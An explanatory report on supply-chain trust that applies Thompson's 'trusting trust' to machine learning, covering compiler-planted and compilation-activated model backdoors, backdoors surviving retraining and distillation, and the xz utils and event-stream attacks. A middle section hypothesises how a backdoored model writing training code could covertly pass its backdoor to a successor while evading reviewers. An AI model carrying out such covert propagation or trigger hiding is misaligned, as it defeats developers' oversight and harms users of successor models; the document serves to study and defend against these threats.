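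A compiler that backdoors neural networks has an easier recognition task than Thompson's, which had to identify one particular program. *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post by the researchers on Light Blue Touchpaper, explains that the compiler only has to recognize what type of model it is compiling, such as an image or text model, and use a trigger that suits it. Developers can change a model a great deal without changing its type.

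The triggers were patterns of repetition that people would be unlikely to notice, such as the spacing between uses of the word "and" in a passage of text. Clifford and colleagues measure how hard a trigger is to guess in bits. Their text example had seven spacings with nine possible values each, so its difficulty was

$$\log_2(9^7) \approx 22 \text{ bits}$$

or about 4.8 million combinations. The pattern did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. The image trigger, a barely visible change to a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in three colors, had 300 bits, which puts it far beyond any search. Testing the compiled model on ordinary inputs would almost certainly not set off either one.

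The ImpNet backdoor worked every time the trigger was present and did not reduce accuracy otherwise. Earlier backdoors usually fell a little short of this, but most had to work through the model's weights. ImpNet detects its trigger with ordinary program logic, so its perfect reliability is less surprising.

The backdoor is also ordinary program logic that an investigator could in principle find. Clifford and colleagues examined a compiled language model with Ghidra, a tool for analyzing machine code. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function in a program of tens of thousands of lines. Some of the added functions had suggestive names, but an attacker who distributes compiled models could remove the names. The researchers concluded that finding the backdoor in the compiled model is generally impractical unless the investigator already knows how the attack works.

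An attacker could get such a backdoor to users by distributing a compiled model or a corrupt compiler, or by contributing code to an open-source compiler, for instance to support a new chip. In the last case, people who examine only the model would miss the attack, but a careful reviewer could find the malicious code in the compiler's public source.

ImpNet does not reproduce itself, because TVM compiles models, not compilers. A user who recompiles the same model with a clean copy of TVM gets a clean result. Wheeler's method should also work on TVM's own executable, since TVM is a conventional program with public source code. Apart from that, the best defense Clifford and colleagues found was to run the compiled model twice, once with a little random noise added to the input, and check whether the answers differ completely. This doubles the computation, and a trigger that still works despite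 the noise would defeat it. They advise people with safety-critical systems to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify.

### An honest compiler that activates a backdoor

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't need a corrupt compiler. The attacker publishes a model in which the trigger has no effect. A user downloads the model, tests it and finds nothing wrong, then compiles it with an unmodified compiler, which produces a copy with a working backdoor.

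The attack exploits the rounding differences that also make training runs hard to repeat. A compiler might simplify

$$\frac{(0.1x + 0.3) - 0.1}{\sqrt{1.0}} \quad\text{to}\quad 0.1x + 0.2$$

In exact arithmetic, a model would give the same results before and after compilation, but rounding can make them differ slightly. Chen and colleagues compared image classifiers before and after compilation and found that the outputs differed by about a millionth at most. No predictions changed on the 100 random inputs they tried for each model. Their attack adjusts a model so that, when the input contains a trigger, a difference this small determines whether certain values inside the network cross a threshold. Later layers then turn that difference into a wrong answer.

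Tests of the attack covered six image classifiers and three compilers, on both an ordinary processor and a graphics card. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's answer no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors scored the models much like clean ones. After compilation, the trigger produced that answer on 96.6% to 100% of inputs. On inputs without the trigger, the original and compiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time, so comparing them would have given a user no reason to suspect a backdoor. The attack also succeeded 99% of the time on two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa.

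Chen and colleagues could also aim the backdoor at one combination of compiler and hardware. A version made for PyTorch's compiler on a graphics card succeeded 99.8% of the time on that setup and about 11% of the time on others, which is roughly chance for a classifier with ten categories. Someone who tested the compiled model on an ordinary processor would have missed the backdoor.

This is a weaker parallel to Thompson's attack than the title suggests. Thompson hid his backdoor in the compiler and left the source code clean. Here the compiler has not been tampered with, and the weights contain everything the attacker needs, although tests on the uncompiled model do not reveal the backdoor. The attacker must also have trained or altered the model, and must know or guess which compiler the user will choose. Backdoors made for one compiler only sometimes worked with others.

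The practical lesson is to test the copy that will run. This is harder because compilation usually strips out the functions for computing gradients (how the output responds to small changes), which some detectors need. The same lesson applies to the quantized copies that many people run at home. Clifford and colleagues cite earlier work on backdoors that stay dormant in a full-precision model and become active when quantization rounds its weights.

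Chen and colleagues also searched 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and reported "natural triggers", which nobody had planted, in 31 of them. They looked for inputs on which a model was almost evenly split between two answers, so that the rounding differences from compilation could change its answer. This shows that compilers do not strictly preserve a model's decisions, but it is not evidence that 31 popular models have backdoors.

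Thompson said he could have used any program that handles other programs, and models likewise depend on a lot of software besides compilers. Diffusion models generate images from random noise. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the function that supplies the noise and left the model file identical to the official release. If the attacker knew the user's prompt in advance, the model reproduced a chosen image exactly in all 100 trials. Without the prompt, the attacker could only make the output somewhat more similar to the chosen image. Comparing the installed software with the official version could expose the attack. The paper calls it inherently undetectable, which is true only of checks on the model and its inputs and outputs.

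### Backdoors that survive retraining

Building a new compiler from clean source does not remove Thompson's backdoor. The closest test for a model is whether a backdoor survives when a developer discards the weights and retrains on clean data.

A backdoor in a model's architecture can survive full retraining. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment by Langford and colleagues, who added a hidden branch to an image classifier's architecture, then reset every weight and retrained the model on clean images. The backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a conventional backdoor in the weights. Retraining replaces the weights but keeps the architecture, so the hidden branch remains.

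Unlike Thompson's backdoor, a backdoor in a neural network's architecture is visible in the source, because developers can inspect the architecture. Inspection may not help much, since only 37% of the professional reviewers in a study by Langford and colleagues noticed the added branch. The backdoor also spreads only when people copy the architecture. A scanner from the security company Protect AI flagged suspicious structures of this kind in models on Hugging Face, but Childress and colleagues say no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them.

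### Backdoors that pass from one model to another

A model can also influence a new model through *distillation*, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", usually to get a smaller model with similar abilities. Because the teacher produces examples for the student, distillation is more like one compiler building the next than ordinary retraining is.

Ordinary backdoors mostly fail to pass from teacher to student. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored versions of Llama 2, which would answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, into clean models. They used Alpaca, a popular instruction dataset that contained no attack. The most effective backdoor worked 93% of the time in the teacher but 2% of the time in the student, and no student exceeded 6%.

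Attackers usually choose rare triggers to avoid setting them off by accident. Few Alpaca instructions contained these triggers, so the student models' training data included very few examples of the teacher's responses to them.

De Muri and colleagues then designed a backdoor to survive distillation. Its trigger combines several words that are each common but rarely appear together. The full trigger almost never comes up during distillation, so the teacher's answers look normal. But each word alone slightly raises the probability that the teacher assigns to a harmful answer. In the kind of distillation they studied, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, not just the text the teacher writes, so it picks up these small shifts.

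With Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher and a related three-billion-parameter model as the student, the backdoor worked in the student up to about 60% of the time. Students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers about 10% of the time, or 20% after distillation on math problems. The attacker had to guess which dataset the user would choose, but the backdoor often passed to the student even when the guess was wrong.

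This is evidence that a backdoor can pass to a new model through clean prompts, but the transfer is far from Thompson's exact copying. The backdoor weakened in a single step, and the transfer depended on a user who had access to the teacher's probabilities and chose to distill from it.

*Subliminal learning* is a related effect that does not require access to probabilities. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that a teacher with some trait, such as a preference for owls, can pass it to a student through seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. Filtering out mentions of owls doesn't prevent this, because the data contains none. The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, meaning that both started from the same weights.

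De Muri and colleagues distinguish subliminal learning from the transfer of a backdoor. In subliminal learning, the teacher already has the trait when it generates the data, so the data carries some pattern that a user might in principle detect. A backdoored teacher, however, behaves normally until it encounters the trigger. Subliminal learning therefore shows that harmless-looking data can transmit a trait, but not that it can transmit a backdoor.

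Because the effect depends on a shared base model, it should be weak or absent when a developer trains a new model from scratch, starting from different weights. The danger is greater on a model hub, where many models are fine-tuned versions of the same few open-weight models. People who use one of these to generate training data for another would be pairing models that share a base without thinking about it.

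### Whether a model could corrupt its successor

Thompson's compiler could corrupt its next version because it compiled that version. AI companies now use models to do much of the work of building new ones. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure covers merged code in general, so it does not show how much of the training pipeline Claude wrote or how carefully people checked that work. Models also generate training data for other models, as in distillation.

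To complete Thompson's loop, a backdoored model would have to recognize that it was working on its successor and change the code or data so that the successor acquired both the same backdoor and the tendency to pass it on. Anyone reviewing the code and data would also have to miss these changes.

Recognition seems the easiest of the three properties to achieve, because code for training a language model is distinctive and a capable model can tell what a program is for. The other two are harder to achieve together.

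If the model wrote the backdoor into the training code, a reviewer could find the malicious lines in the repository. Thompson's compiler avoided this by inserting the backdoor during compilation, which left nothing in the source. A model could come closer to Thompson's attack with something like Wheeler's pop-up attack, in which the malicious code is present for one training run and removed before the next. The effect would remain in the weights of the model trained in that run, and that model could write the malicious code again later.

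A backdoor would be easier to hide in training data, because there is far more of it and subliminal learning shows that the harmful part need not look harmful. But the backdoor would be copied less reliably. Thompson's backdoor contained its own text and could reproduce it perfectly, while a model would have to generate examples that lead another model to learn the same hidden behavior. The distillation results suggest that much of the effect can be lost in one generation, and a self-reproducing backdoor would have to keep working over many generations.

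Thompson's vertical tab example may be a better guide than his login backdoor to how a trait could persist through generated data. The later compiler source did not contain the number 11, the code for the vertical tab, but every compiler still used it because an earlier one had. Similarly, developers could search all the human-written text in the training set without finding where the trait came from. Thompson remarked that the compiler was the closest thing to a "learning" program he had seen.

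No one has publicly confirmed a case of a self-reproducing backdoor passing from a model to its successor in this way. Researchers have demonstrated some of the necessary parts separately, but in the distillation experiments they planted the backdoor and ran the training themselves, and the student model did not then set up the training of another model.

### Why double-compiling does not work for training

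Wheeler's method would be valuable for neural networks if it worked, because it can expose a backdoor without knowledge of the trigger. But training doesn't meet the method's conditions, since outsiders rarely have the data, which is part of the source, and the same training run usually gives different results on different hardware. Developers could fix both problems at some expense, but a more basic one would remain.

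A compiler's source code specifies exactly what the compiler should do. Any correct compiler can translate it into a program that behaves the same way, which is why T's version can stand in for an honest A. Training data and code specify a model's behavior less completely. Two developers could train on the same data with different software and get models that disagree on many questions, even if neither made a mistake.

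Suppose a developer suspects that a model, M, inherited a backdoor from the teacher that generated its training data. To test this, the developer has an unrelated teacher, T, generate new data and trains a student on it. That student then generates another dataset, and the developer trains a second student on that. For compilers, the second step removes T's influence, because the intermediate compiler chooses its instructions exactly as A's source specifies. But a student model learns T's habits and passes some of them on, so the final model would differ from M whether or not M had a backdoor.

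Comparing the two models' outputs instead of their weights does not solve the problem. The outputs would differ on many harmless inputs, and the comparison would reveal the backdoor only if the test inputs happened to include the trigger.

Repeating the original training run exactly, as Gensyn made possible for its small model Open-1B, corresponds only to the preliminary check in Wheeler's method. A backdoor from the teacher's data would pass that check, as Thompson's backdoor does.

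Double-compiling is still useful for the conventional software that training depends on. Wheeler notes that testers can apply it to a whole collection of programs, up to everything that runs on a machine, if the source code is available. This could cover the compilers and libraries on a training cluster, but not drivers or other components whose source is secret.

An older, less ambitious idea may be more practical for the model itself. Wheeler describes Draper's proposal to compile a suspect compiler's source with a different compiler, to remove any backdoor without trying to prove that one existed. A model developer could similarly generate training data with a teacher from an unrelated base model. This should block subliminal learning from the suspect teacher, because such learning depends on a shared base. The developer would then have to trust the new teacher, and would still not know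 whether the old one had a backdoor.

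## Trust in names and maintainers, from typosquatting to xz utils

People who install a package trust that its name refers to the package they meant and that its maintainers will not use it to do harm. Typosquatters exploit trust in names by publishing packages under misspellings of real ones, and their victims have usually never heard of them. The attacker behind the xz utils backdoor exploited trust in maintainers, and published it under the correct name with a valid signature after more than two years of useful work on the project.

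Verifying identity helps only against attacks that rely on misleading names, such as typosquatting. A signature can show that the same person published last year's version and today's, but not what that person intends to do.

### Lookalike names on npm and PyPI

On July 19, 2017, an account called hacktask published a batch of npm packages with names close to those of popular ones. The most successful was `crossenv`, an imitation of `cross-env`. When installed, it sent the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access tokens, to the attacker's server. A user reported it on August 1, and npm removed about 40 packages.

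`crossenv` had 679 downloads before the report, but npm estimated that people had installed it at most 50 times. Automatic copies of the registry typically account for 30 to 40 downloads of any new package, and the attacker had published 16 versions of this one. Download counts can therefore greatly exaggerate the harm from typosquatting.

Most of the 38 names that npm listed were reasonable guesses at a package's name, with a hyphen left out, `.js` added at the end or `node` at the front. A few, such as `mongose` and `ffmepg`, were misspellings. The attacker relied on people typing names from memory and on a registry that gave any unused name to the first person who asked for it. CNCF TAG Security's *HackTask*, part of a catalog of supply chain attacks, notes that typosquatting doesn't require breaking into anything.

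The wave that hit PyPI in March 2024 was much larger. CERT.at's *Hobby hunter notes* (2024), from Austria's computer emergency team, traces it from a single package, `schubismomv3`, which appeared on the evening of March 26. Its author improved it in public over several versions until it could steal browser passwords and replace a cryptocurrency wallet program with a fake. After PyPI removed it, more than 500 similar packages followed, many with names that imitated popular packages, such as `reqzests` for `requests` and `coloramza` for `colorama`.

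The security firm Check Point found that each package came from a different account that uploaded nothing else, according to TechTarget's *Typosquatting campaign, malicious packages slam PyPI*. Banning an account therefore removed only one of the hundreds of packages. PyPI instead stopped accepting new users and projects from 02:16 to 12:56 UTC on March 28, according to Python Infrastructure's *PyPI New User Registration and New Project Creation Temporarily Suspended* (2024). During another suspension, PyPI said the volume of malicious uploads had "outpaced our ability to respond", as quoted in Sophos' *pypi open source code repository deals with manic malware maelstrom*.

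Some of the 2024 names exploited confusion more than typing errors. Cyber Security News lists `pytorch` among them. The machine-learning framework is called PyTorch, but its PyPI package is `torch`, so a beginner could easily type the wrong name. Other names matched modules that come with Python and don't need to be installed. Another targeted people who mistyped the usual command for installing a project's list of requirements.

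Attackers also publish packages under names that AI coding tools tend to make up, a practice called *slopsquatting*. SC Media's *PhantomRaven malware distributed via npm package registry* reports a campaign on npm that combined slopsquatting with ordinary typosquatting to steal developers' credentials. Coding agents also install packages on their own, usually without anyone reviewing the packages. The firm Bloom Security estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, not counting dependencies.

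On March 28, 2024, CERT.at was fairly unconcerned about that year's wave because the packages ran suspicious code during installation, which is one of the first things malware hunters check, and PyPI often removes such packages within minutes. It advised readers to worry instead about more advanced threats, such as backdoors in popular libraries. The xz backdoor, which had been in circulation for more than a month, became public the next day.

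### When the name is right and the publisher is not

In June 2026, attackers took over abandoned packages on the Arch User Repository (AUR), a collection of build scripts that Arch Linux users write for one another, and changed the build instructions to install malware. Help Net Security's *Fake Arch Linux AUR packages exploit typos to run malware* (2026) cites an estimate that this may have affected about 1,500 packages. Careful typing would not have protected users, because the packages kept the names they had been known by for years after the attackers took over.

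The AUR also had a case of plain typosquatting in October 2026. One fake package, `yyay`, imitated `yay`, a tool for installing AUR software. It pointed to the real program's source and ran the attacker's code with full control of the machine. An AUR maintainer deleted the fakes within an hour of the first report.

Trusted publishing lets an approved build workflow publish a package without a stored password, but even this can depend on a name that has changed hands. Until recently, npm identified the approved GitHub repository by name alone. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could often register the old name and publish new versions of the package. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that Bloom Security found more than 1,500 exposed packages. Bloom demonstrated the attack on its own package,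 and it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw.

A release published through the flaw would have had a valid provenance attestation. The attacker's repository, listed in the attestation, would have had the name users expected, so a check that compared only names would have passed. GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on October 2, 2026. The first successful release now ties the package to the repository's permanent identity, which does not change when somebody reuses the name.

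Model hubs are open to similar attacks. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, so an attacker can imitate either, and researchers have already studied malicious repositories that pose as popular models. Names are also less useful for judging who published something than they are on PyPI, because people looking for a quantized copy of a well-known model expect to find it under an account they don't recognize. Few seem to check whose account it is. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched for code that used 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged. Most of the flags indicated risk and did not prove that the publisher was malicious. Of these models, 3,757 (22%) were referenced in at least one open-source project. In the recurring patterns of code that loaded the models, the researchers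 found no sign that anyone had verified where a model came from.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

xz utils is a set of compression tools that includes liblzma, a library used by many other programs. Lasse Collin had helped to design its file format in the 2000s and in 2021 was still maintaining the project, unpaid and largely alone.

The attacker wanted access to OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not itself use the compression library liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and several other Linux distributions modify it to work with systemd, the software that starts and stops a machine's services. The systemd library did use liblzma, so a backdoor in liblzma could reach OpenSSH's login checks.

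*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins its account of "Jia Tan" on October 29, 2021, when somebody using that name sent the project a harmless settings file for text editors. More patches followed, which also look harmless in hindsight. Collin accepted the first in early 2022.

In April 2022 someone calling himself Jigar Kumar began to complain that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. A month later someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologized for being slow and mentioned that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in the future. Kumar then wrote that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer.

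Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded the list that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it but that the community wanted more, and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On June 29 Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

Kumar and Ens were probably invented. Many of the email addresses used in the campaign have never appeared anywhere else, even in data stolen from other websites. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) counted eight new people on the mailing list during this phase, six of whom were active only then. They found no direct link between the other accounts and Jia Tan, so the evidence of coordination is circumstantial, but it is hard to explain without coordination.

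Control of the project then passed to Jia Tan in small steps.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 28, 2022 | Joins the project's organization on GitHub |
| November 30, 2022 | Starts receiving bug reports, through an address shared with Collin |
| December 30, 2022 | Adds changes directly to the code repository |
| March 18, 2023 | Publishes version 5.4.2 |
| March 20, 2023 | Redirects bug reports from Google's automated testing service |
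| January 19, 2024 | Moves the project's website to GitHub and gains control of it |

Przymus and Durieux give different dates for some of these steps and put Jia Tan's first release in December 2022.

Przymus and Durieux examined 1,020 code changes, 307 mailing-list messages and the xz utils project's activity on GitHub. Jia Tan reviewed other people's code competently, answered questions and announced releases, but contributed more documentation and translation than code. Only eight of Jia Tan's changes were malicious, all in 2024. The researchers conclude that the rest would have been hard to distinguish from the work of an enthusiastic volunteer.

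That makes contributors hard to screen. A maintainer who suspected every stranger who offered help would lose that help, and Collin clearly needed it. The maintainer of event-stream had also handed that package to a volunteer in 2018.

Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make this kind of attack take less work, because the models can easily automate routine fixes and translations. They suspect that Jia Tan was already using translation software, given the number of languages involved. One of their suggestions is to credit automated changes to the tool instead of the person who ran it, so that nobody earns trust by submitting them. But this would depend on contributors admitting they used a tool, which an attacker has no reason to do.

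### The backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1

Many open-source projects distribute their source code as both a repository and a release archive. The repository records every change and who made it. The archive is a compressed file that a maintainer prepares and signs, and Linux distributions often build their packages from it. The archive normally contains build scripts that are not in the repository, so a difference between the two does not look suspicious.

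Jia Tan added the larger part of the backdoor to the repository on February 23, 2024, hidden in binary files in a folder of test data. A compression library's tests need such files, including deliberately damaged ones, to check that the library handles them correctly. According to a note in the folder, written long before Jia Tan arrived, people had made many of the files by hand, so there was no better "source code" for them than the files themselves.

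Two of the new files contained a script and an *object file* (compiled machine code that can be linked into a program), both compressed and scrambled. Freund (2024) pointed out in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that none of the tests in version 5.6.0 used these files.

The smaller part was a modified build script, which Jia Tan put only in the release archive for version 5.6.0, published on February 24. During a build, the script extracted the hidden code from the test files and added the object file to liblzma. *The xz attack shell script* (2024) describes the modifications as fairly plausible at a glance. They included a higher version number and an updated copyright year.

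The backdoored library replaced a function that OpenSSH used to check login keys. Only someone with the attacker's private key could use the backdoor, which let them run commands on the server without logging in.

Accounts differ on where the altered archive was available. Freund found it among the releases on GitHub, whereas Securelist's *XZ backdoor story* says it came only from the project's website, which Jia Tan controlled. Collin's statement, *xz backdoor* (2024), confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the archives and that the code needed to activate the test files was never in the repository.

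In early March, a bug in version 5.6.0 caused Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, to begin reporting problems at the point where the backdoor started. Jia Tan published a fix that was only a distraction, then replaced the two test files with corrected ones. In the accompanying note, Jia Tan wrote that the originals had contained random data from their own machine, and that a constant seed would make the new files easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day, March 9, and could also pick up new scripts from test files added later, so the attacker would not have to keep inventing reasons to replace the old ones.

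The attacker may also have been in a hurry, because on February 29 a developer had proposed removing liblzma from systemd's library, which would have kept the backdoor from reaching OpenSSH. Jia Tan and others urged distributions to adopt the new version of xz. One of the others, "Hans Jansen", had contributed the feature that let the backdoor take control when OpenSSH started, and seems to have no other presence online. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether that contribution was genuine.

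Freund, who had been investigating slow logins, warned Debian on March 28, so the backdoor's dwell time was 33 days. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not their main stable releases. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it.

### The checks that the attacker avoided

| Choice | Check it avoided |
|---|---|
| Earning release rights instead of stealing a password | Protection against stolen accounts, and signature checks |
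| Putting the build script only in the release archive | Review of changes in the repository |
| Altering a kind of script that archives often include | Comparison of the archive's file list with the repository's |
| Hiding the object file in binary test data | Line-by-line code review |
| Acting only in builds of Debian or RPM packages on common Linux hardware | Trial builds by developers and investigators |
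| Staying inactive when it detected certain debugging tools | Analysis of the running program |

The signature worked as designed. Fedora's package had included Jia Tan's public key since May 2023, and Persson noted in a message to a Fedora mailing list that the same key had apparently signed both the older archives and the new ones. A valid signature was consistent with both explanations Persson could think of, that somebody had prepared the attack for a long time or that somebody had stolen an honest developer's key and accounts.

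Stronger proof of identity might have deterred Jia Tan, since people who publish under their legal names risk prosecution. It would do little to stop a well-funded group, which could recruit a real person or supply false papers. A maintainer with a verified identity can also later decide to do harm, or be pressured into it.

A check on how the archive was made would have been more useful. Arch Linux switched to building xz directly from the repository on the day Freund raised the alarm. Such a build would have left out the malicious script, and without it the test files would have done nothing. Requiring an attestation that the archive came from an automated build of the repository would also have forced Jia Tan to commit the script to the repository. Jia Tan had permission to do that, but other people would then have had a chance to notice the script.

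### A file that nobody expects to read

The xz payload was in a file nobody expected to read, which is the most important detail of the attack for models. Reviewers could read nearly everything else in xz. In a model repository, they can read the model card and a few configuration files, but almost all the data is in the weights, which they can't read. An attacker can therefore hide something in a model without having to add an unreadable file or justify its presence.

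The xz test files were harmless without the build script. The script was the easiest part of the attack to detect, because it was ordinary text that a suspicious reader could have found and understood. A backdoor in a model's weights needs no such script. The software that users already trust to run the model calculates with those weights, so it will activate the backdoor whenever the trigger appears.

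Attackers give up some control by using weights instead of code. The object file in xz contained machine instructions, so it could do whatever OpenSSH had permission to do. Weights in a format such as safetensors can only change the model's output, so the damage depends on what people do with that output or what tools they let the model use.

According to the note in the xz test folder, the files were their own best source. This is partly true of model weights, since outsiders can seldom repeat the training run that produced them. The excuse is weaker for a quantized copy of an open-weight model, because anyone can recreate the copy from the original weights if the publisher records how it rounded them.

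Jia Tan's stated reason for replacing the test files would also work for a model. Someone who publishes quantized models might replace a file and say that the new one fixes a rounding bug. Publishers also replace files to fix real bugs, and doing so can change many of the numbers in a file at once. Comparing the two files would confirm that they differ, but not that the explanation is true.

### Who stands behind popular models

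xz was vulnerable because so much depended on one tired person. If a few individuals also stand behind many heavily downloaded models, the same kind of takeover could work there.

Large companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, and a patient volunteer is unlikely to gain control of their releases the way one did with xz utils. Meta, for example, would not let a stranger release the next Llama in response to hostile emails. A company can pay several people to share the work and require more than one of them to approve a release. Companies have other weaknesses, as the SolarWinds attack showed.

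The objection is much weaker for the versions other people make from those models. Nguyen and colleagues describe a sentiment classifier, a model that labels text as positive or negative, published by an account called lxyuan. The account appears to belong to an individual, and the model's name suggests it is a distilled version of an existing one. The model had more than 655,000 downloads and 594 references across 449 code repositories, and 82 applications on Hugging Face used it. Other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it, and some inherited the unsafe file format that had caused the scanner to flag the original.

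Nguyen and colleagues chose this model to illustrate how a risk spreads, so it cannot show how common such cases are. The claim that few maintainers are responsible for popular models is plausible for conversions and fine-tunes, but examples like this one do not establish it. Testing it would require data on how downloads are distributed among accounts and how many people can publish from each, since one account may belong to a single hobbyist or a whole company. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, as the automatic copying of `crossenv` showed.

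Compromising a single account can still do a lot of harm if that account publishes many artifacts. According to ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, an attacker used one compromised maintainer account in May 2026 to publish 639 malicious versions of npm packages within an hour. An account that publishes hundreds of quantized models would be a similarly attractive target, and people who use those models could be at risk even if the account's owner is honest.

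A patient attacker might find models easier to compromise than xz in one respect, because there is no maintainer to displace. Jia Tan needed Collin to hand over control, since distributions took xz from his project, but anyone can publish a quantized copy of an open-weight model from a new account. The attacker could promptly publish accurate copies for a year or two, build up a following and then alter one. An attacker could also attempt a more conventional takeover, for instance of open-source quantization software, where contributors submit patches much as they did to xz.

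Developers could make the first approach harder by publishing and signing quantized copies themselves, which would give users less reason to rely on strangers. This would not work for most fine-tuned models, because people download them for changes the original developer did not make.

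## Payloads aimed at one target, from event-stream to trigger phrases in models

After Freund raised the alarm about xz utils, anyone could extract the hidden code from the test files and study it. An attacker who used the JavaScript package event-stream in 2018 made such study harder by encrypting the payload. The key was a line of text from the attacker's only target, a bitcoin wallet called Copay. Millions of downloads included the payload, but very few went to projects that contained the text needed to decrypt it.

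Researchers have built language models that, like the event-stream payload, stay dormant until a trigger appears, and someone who has the whole model file may still not know what the trigger is.

### How the attack reached Copay

Programmers use event-stream to handle data that arrives piece by piece. Dominic Tarr wrote it, along with several hundred other npm packages, and by 2018 he had not used it for years. It still had between 1.5 and 2 million downloads a week, and 3,931 other packages depended on it, according to *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor* (Grander and Tal, 2018).

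That summer somebody using the name right9ctrl offered to take over the work. Tarr said the person had emailed him and asked, "so I gave it to him", according to eWeek's *Node.js Event-Stream Hack Exposes Supply Chain Security Risks*. In his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018), Tarr added that npm developers had commonly shared publishing rights since the registry's early days, and that an author gets nothing from maintaining a popular package once it stops being fun.

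The newcomer also had a plausible feature to add. In 2015 a user had asked for a flatmap function in event-stream, and Tarr had said he would accept one. Grander and Tal suspect the attacker found this exchange and planned the attack around it.

| Date in 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 5 | An account named Antonio Macias publishes flatmap-stream, which is harmless at this point |
| September 5 | right9ctrl releases event-stream 3.3.5 after a few innocent changes |
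| September 9 | right9ctrl releases version 3.3.6, which depends on flatmap-stream |
| September 16 | right9ctrl removes the dependency and releases version 4.0.0 |
| October 5 | flatmap-stream 0.1.1 appears on npm with the malicious code |
| November 20 | A GitHub user reports a suspected attack |
| November 26 | npm removes flatmap-stream and event-stream 3.3.6 |

The attack relied on how JavaScript projects specify their dependencies. A project usually accepts a range of versions, and the range `^3.3.5` covers every later release below 4.0.0. Projects with that range moved automatically to event-stream 3.3.6, but not to 4.0.0, which was clean. From October 5, version 3.3.6 brought in the malicious release of flatmap-stream.

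By the time the malicious code existed, the newest version of event-stream no longer used flatmap-stream. A reviewer who read only the latest source would have found nothing wrong, as with Wheeler's pop-up attack on compilers. The code was also missing from flatmap-stream's public repository. It was only in the npm package, at the end of a *minified* file, one that a tool has shortened to load faster, which also makes it hard to read.

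Grander and Tal put the number of downloads at 8 million. CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability* gives a rough estimate of over 12 million, found by multiplying event-stream's weekly downloads by the length of the attack. That estimate includes people who had a clean version. Both figures are much larger than the number of victims, because the payload had no effect on almost all of the machines that downloaded the package.

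### The loader, the injector and the harvester

*A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis et al., 2022) divides the malicious code into three parts, which can be called the loader, the injector and the harvester.

The loader ran wherever a program loaded the package. When a developer runs one of a project's scripts, npm makes the project's description available to the programs that script starts. The loader used this description as the key to decrypt a block of data disguised as a test file. In almost every project the decryption failed and the loader ignored the error, but Copay's description, "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet", was the right key and decrypted the injector.

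The injector ran only when a developer was building a release of Copay for phones or desktop computers, so Copay's internal test builds remained clean. It decrypted the harvester with the same key and wrote it into a barcode library that Copay already used. After the build, it restored the original file and reset its timestamps, much as SUNSPOT had to clean up after each Orion build.

The harvester reached Copay's users inside the finished app. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), it looked for accounts with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys to the attacker's server. This seems correct, because the decrypted code, which Aha!'s *event-stream vulnerability explained* reproduces, skips accounts below those thresholds. Arvanitis and colleagues, however, write at one point that the harvester sent account details regardless of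 balance.

Copay's developers at first said that no public release contained the code. BitPay, the company behind the wallet, later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained it. The company fixed the problem in 5.2.0 and told users to move their money to new wallets. Arvanitis and colleagues say that the attack directly affected several users, but BitPay's statement has no figure for thefts.

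### What encryption adds to a condition

Attackers have always been able to write malware that acts only on certain machines. The simplest way is a conditional test, such as an instruction to delete files if the computer has a particular name. An analyst who reads the code learns both the name and what the malware would do on that computer.

A *keyed payload* uses something from the target's environment as both its trigger condition and its decryption key. Analysts elsewhere can have a complete copy of the file and still not know what the payload does or whom it targets.

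The idea of a payload that activates only on its target is twenty years older than event-stream. Riordan and Schneier (1998), in *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents*, considered programs that move between computers, including some whose owners want to reverse-engineer them. Such a program would carry instructions that it could not decrypt until it reached the right environment. They compared it to the sleeper agents of Cold War films.

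One of their constructions works as follows. Let $N$ be something the program can observe, such as the name of a computer on the local network, and let $H$ be a one-way function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The program's author encrypts the instructions with the key $K = H(N)$. The program carries the encrypted instructions and the value $M = H(H(N))$. It then hashes everything it observes twice:

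$$\text{if } H(H(N)) = M, \text{ then } K = H(N)$$

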